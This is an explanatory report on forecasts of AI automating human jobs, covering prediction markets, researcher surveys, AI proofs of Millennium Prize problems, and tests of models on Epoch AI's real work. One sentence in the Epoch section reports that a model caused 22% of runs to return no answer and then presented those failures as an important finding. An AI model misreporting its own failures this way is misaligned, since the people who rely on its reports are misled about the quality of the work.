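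| Market | Estimate | Traders | Amount traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of jobs before 2045 | 14% | 7 | Ṁ878 |
| Year in which half of jobs have gone | May 2058 | 3 | Ṁ53 |
| Year in which 90% of jobs have gone | November 2057 | 4 | Ṁ59 |
| Next researcher survey dates full automation after 2080 | 69% | 4 | Ṁ54 |

The estimate for 90% of jobs is from 2026 and the others are from 2025. Manifold gives new users Ṁ1,000 to start trading, so one newcomer could bet more than everyone who had traded in any of these markets.

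The prices are inconsistent, since AI cannot take 90% of jobs six months before it takes half. In 2025, a separate market gave a 22% chance that AI would take half of human jobs before 2030, but the chance of that happening before 2045 must be at least as high. Another gave a 61% chance that more than 97% of jobs would be fully automated before 2075, while the chance of AI taking half of jobs by then was only 50%. Differences in wording might explain that last pair, because a job can be automated while the person who did it finds other work. But in a busy market, traders would buy the underpriced side of such pairs and sell the overpriced side until most of the inconsistencies disappeared.

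The estimated years also depend on the available answers. Both markets offer decades from the 2030s to the 2090s, with no option for "later" or "never", so a trader who expects people to keep working after 2100 has no matching answer to buy. The last three decades have the same price, probably because nobody has bet on them separately. An earlier version, Manifold's *Before what year will AI take 50% of human jobs?*, ended without a result after its author decided the wording was confusing.

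*Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance* avoids the long wait because it is about a publication. Traders predict whether the next AI Impacts survey will give a date after 2080 for full automation of labor. The 2023 survey gave 2116. Like LEAP's question about votes, it rewards people for predicting other people's opinions, so a trader who was sure that full automation would come in 2040 but that researchers would say 2110 should buy "yes".

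### Why century-long questions reward accuracy poorly

Suppose a market in real money offers a share that pays $1 in 90 years if machines can do every occupation by then. The share costs 50 cents, and a trader has good reasons to put the chance at 60%. If *p* is the price, *q* the trader's probability and *T* the number of years until the market pays, the expected return per year is

(*q* / *p*)^(1/*T*) − 1.

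| Years until payment | Expected yearly return at 60% | Yearly return if the trader is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| 90 | 0.2% | 0.8% |

If a safe bond pays 4% a year, the trader should correct the price of the one-year question and ignore the 90-year one. Even someone certain that full automation was coming would earn more from the bond. A wrong price can therefore last for decades. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* gives this as one reason such markets hardly exist. It proposes contracts that run for one, two or five years, with AI companies or donors paying people to trade them.

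Play money does not solve the problem, because traders on Manifold can't use mana staked in a long-dated market for quicker bets. In *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, one trader says that long-dated markets about AI disaster "trade more like opinion polls", partly for this reason.

Metaculus forecasters also have to wait for their reward, though they don't tie up any money. The *Labor Automation Tournament* has $35,000 in prizes, including $20,000 for long-term forecasts that will be paid in 2036. If the 61 people who have forecast employment in 2035 shared that $20,000 equally, each would get $328, worth about $220 today at 4% interest. This is a small prize for a hard problem, though forecasters also care about their reputations and enjoy the work.

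Neither motive is strong for a question about 2116, because most of today's forecasters will be dead before anyone can score their forecasts. No platform has a record on forecasts made a century in advance. Metaculus can show that events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, but only for questions that already have answers, and it acknowledges that even the Hub's questions run longer than most of those.

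## How the forecasts have fared by December 2026

It is too early to score forecasts of full automation by 2040 or 2116, but the surveys also asked about narrower milestones, and a few of those now have outcomes. In 2023, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave AI an even chance of proving publishable theorems by about 2045 and of solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2050. AI solved such a problem in September 2026.

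### Mathematics came more than twenty years early

The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million reward. Mathematicians had solved only one before an OpenAI model settled a second, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem, as Quanta Magazine explains it, was whether a flow can develop a point where the fluid moves infinitely fast, and the model proved that it can. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had made a rival announcement 12 hours earlier, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports rumors about where the proof came from, which OpenAI denied. The dispute is about credit and does not affect the date the problem was solved.

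Two more Millennium Prize problems were solved in the following months. One concerned Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of its proof. The other was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20, 2026 that he and the company's model Claude had proved it.

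Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the logic.

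Claude and Levent Alpöge worked on this proof together for months. In the announcement, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge writes that he steered the work toward a promising analogy with a simpler case, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasts this expert-guided work with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

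Those October results matter more for the milestone about publishable theorems. The survey's wording requires AI to come up with such theorems as well as prove them, routinely and autonomously. Hundreds of results from single prompts are good evidence that AI can do the proving, but people mostly chose the problems, so it is less certain that AI can come up with the theorems. In at least one partial exception, according to Anthropic, an employee asked a research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it improved a related result, raising the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

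Forecasters who could follow all this as it happened were surprised too. According to Mowshowitz, the Metaculus date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s as late as July 2026 and around 2035 just before the proof was announced. He points out that some of those forecasts were probably stale, because many people do not update their answers. After the proof, traders on a real-money market raised the chance that P versus NP, another Millennium Prize problem, would be solved before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction.

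The survey forecast was badly wrong as a date but less so as a probability. If the chance of solving a long-standing problem were the same every year and reached 50% after 27 years, the chance within the first three would be

1 − 0.5^(3/27) ≈ 7%.

The same calculation gives 9% for publishable theorems. Events given a 7% chance sometimes happen, and these two milestones largely depend on the same abilities, so together they count as little more than one surprise. The December 2024 round's date of about 2054 looks worse, since AI solved such a problem less than two years later.

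### The other milestones from 2023

Most of the survey's other dates are still in the future.

| Milestone | Even chance, according to the 2023 survey | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | about 2050 | Met in September 2026 |
| Prove publishable theorems and choose which to prove | about 2045 | Proving largely met in 2026, choosing in doubt |
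| Fine-tune an open language model | by 2028 | Probably met early |
| Fold laundry, assemble LEGO | by the mid-2030s | Not yet due |
| Truck driver's whole job | about 2035 | Not yet due |
| Install the wiring in a house | after 2033 | Not yet due |
| Surgeon's and AI researcher's whole jobs | after 2050 | Not yet due |

The entry on fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular purpose) rests on indirect evidence. By the end of 2025, an AI system had scored above human experts on a set of similar machine learning problems.

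A table like this, made three years after a survey, is bound to make the forecasters look too cautious, because a milestone forecast for 2033 can be reached early but cannot yet be late. The survey's definition of feasibility has a similar effect, because it does not require anyone to have built the machine. A machine that folds laundry proves that the task is feasible, but the lack of one is little evidence that it isn't.

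In the 2016 survey, researchers who answered in years gave a median of ten years for an even chance of automating truck drivers, which ends in 2026. People still drive almost all trucks. Machines may already be capable of the job, but the researchers who answered in 2023 evidently thought that would take some time, since they put the date at about 2035. Half of forecasts that give an even chance should also fail. Still, the two surveys suggest that researchers expected AI to do advanced mathematics too late and may have expected it to drive trucks too early.

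The survey's respondents also got the order of events wrong. In 2023 they expected machines to replace truck drivers and retail salespeople about 15 years before solving a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. For anyone using the survey to predict which occupations will be automated last, that mistake matters more than the error in any single date.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

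A forecasting survey run by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, gives a cleaner test because every question had a deadline at the end of 2025. Its 421 participants, who came mostly through social media and the site's newsletter, expected far faster progress than the researchers did. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Epoch AI reviewed how their forecasts turned out.

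| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems, experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
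| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The group's forecasts were very close on two benchmarks, somewhat too high on software and much too low on security. Some respondents had expected companies to keep quiet about high security scores because these would draw attention to the danger of cyberattacks. The starting figures for several benchmarks were also slightly out of date, because OpenAI announced a stronger model, o3, around the time the survey opened.

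The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, partly because the $4.7 billion starting figure used an August 2024 number for OpenAI. Epoch AI calculates that the true rate at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Even someone who started from that figure and expected revenue to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion. So even people who were unusually excited about AI underestimated how much customers would pay for it.

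This record does little to settle who is right about full automation. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did no better on the year's questions than those who expected it later, and perhaps slightly worse. One reason is that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about how closely benchmarks track useful work. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who has argued that AI is decades away from transforming the economy, and Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031. Much of their disagreement is of this kind, so another year of accurate benchmark forecasts will not resolve it.

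### How AI does on whole jobs

The best way to test that link is to give AI work that someone is paid to do and judge the result as an employer would. Epoch AI has done this with its own jobs. An early attempt in February 2026 covered one researcher's tasks, and the AI agents failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported on a larger test in October. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), that test covered 11 tasks and six models, with work ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

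Graders checked the work on each task against a list of requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average. As Hong and colleagues point out, every piece of work in the test would still have been sent back for revision or rejected if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. A chart by Fable 5.1 was too cluttered to read easily, even though the model had seen many examples of Epoch AI's style.

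Models improved quickly after that, but not to the level of an employee. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they roughly tie on an index of many benchmarks. Two Claude models did analyze a data center as well as a hired contractor would. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

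A model's average score can rise while none of its work is acceptable, because an employer needs nearly everything to be right. Suppose a task has ten requirements and the model's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

These figures are only illustrative, because some requirements are much harder than others. But an employer who wants to stop checking the work would benefit far more from a rise from 82% to 99% than from the rise from 65% to 82%, which hardly helps. Reaching 82% therefore doesn't mean that automation is four-fifths complete, and the final increase could bring a sudden change.

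The average also leaves out work that AI has already taken over. Epoch AI removed a simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and it now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks once models master them, the score will stay below 100% no matter how much of the staff's work AI does.

AI's results are similar on freelance work, which is more varied. The Remote Labor Index contains real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People compare each AI submission with the version a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's version is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, about twice the score of Claude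 Opus 4.8. That is a fast, roughly sixfold rise, but evaluators still judged the AI's work worse than the professional's on about five projects in six. More recent models have appeared since.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report an even lower score in *GDPx*. The best model gets 12% on their benchmark of the same name, which covers work in areas such as chip design, law and finance. They chose fields where the most advanced AI would be especially valuable, left out others such as insurance and real estate, and reject weighting a benchmark by each industry's share of the economy. The 12% therefore reflects how hard their tasks are and is not an estimate of how much professional work machines can do.

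None of these tests includes nursing, plumbing or other physical work. They show that in late 2026 AI could not reliably replace people even in jobs done entirely on a computer, where it is strongest.

### Earlier forecasts about occupations

The best-known forecast of this kind dates from 2013, when Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They asked machine learning researchers to judge which of 70 occupations were automatable, trained a statistical model on those judgments and on O\*NET's descriptions of the jobs, and applied the model to 702 occupations. "High risk" meant a probability above 70%.

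Frey and Osborne's 47% was an estimate of what machines would be technically able to do. They expressly declined to say how many jobs would disappear, and their two decades run until 2033, so employment figures can't refute the estimate, though people often treat it as a failed prediction of mass unemployment. In February 2026 about 62% of American adults were working or looking for work, roughly one point fewer than in 2013, and an aging population would have lowered the figure anyway.

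A fairer criticism is that they misjudged which jobs were most at risk. They found the risk greatest for occupations with low pay and little formal education, and they saw creative intelligence as one of the main obstacles to automation. Since then AI has advanced fastest in mathematics, programming and writing. The researchers in the 2023 survey made much the same mistake when they predicted that AI would be able to drive trucks before it could solve open problems in mathematics. Both groups seem to have assumed that what is hard for people would also be hard for machines.

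Official forecasters have also had limited success in forecasting individual occupations, despite their long experience. Massenkoff's 2025 study of the US government's occupational projections found that they usually got the direction of change right but added little to what one could predict by extending past trends. Specialists made those projections using detailed data and looking only about ten years ahead, whereas forecasts for every occupation a century ahead have much less evidence to draw on.

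### What early milestones imply for full automation

Correcting the later dates in proportion to the survey's most striking error would be a mistake, because it assumes that every other forecast was wrong to the same degree and in the same direction. The wait for a solution to a long-standing mathematical problem was three years instead of 27. If the 93-year wait for all occupations shrank by the same factor, full automation would arrive in early 2034. Using the forecast for truck drivers instead would move the date later.

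The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, gives a better argument for taking the mathematics seriously. For decades, people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a sign of very advanced AI, whereas one could suspect that the famous problems AI solved earlier just happened to suit it. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything with a definite test of success, including improving AI itself.

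Lean can check within hours whether a model's proof is valid, and the model can try again as often as its owners can afford. Much paid work has no such test. No program can confirm that a research plan is worth pursuing or that a chart makes its point, and Hong and colleagues found that models did worst on open-ended tasks like these. This makes the gap between the Riemann hypothesis and a rejected chart much less strange. How far the gap narrows depends on whether AI developers can find good substitutes for a definite test, and the jump from 65% to 82% at Epoch AI suggests that they are making progress.

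The evidence since 2023 counts strongly against the most distant dates forecast for automating non-physical work. Someone who expected desk work to take until the 22nd century to automate probably thought that original reasoning by machines was far off, but in mathematics, at least, it was not. The evidence counts less clearly against a date such as 2045, since models still fail at ordinary office tasks.

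Physical work limits how far this can move a forecast for all occupations. Full automation requires both kinds of work, so

chance of full automation = chance for non-physical work × chance for physical work, if non-physical work is automatable.

Suppose a forecaster had given these a 50% and a 40% chance of happening by 2060, which multiply to an overall chance of 20%. If the forecaster raises the first to 90% after the events of 2026 and leaves the second at 40%, the overall chance rises to 36%. Even certainty about desk work would raise it only to 40%.

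The second number should probably rise too, because AI that is good at research could help to design better robots and the software that controls them. But robots have to be cheap enough as well as capable enough, and engineers must build and test them in real kitchens and on building sites, where each attempt takes time and can break things. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weak evidence about how long this work will take.

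It is somewhat better evidence about new occupations. The hope that new work will keep people ahead of AI depends on their having an advantage at things nobody has done before, and solving an open problem is one of those things. People may keep an advantage in deciding which problems are worth solving, which they still mostly do. But very few people today earn their living by choosing problems for others to solve, so it is unclear whether that could support a large number of jobs.
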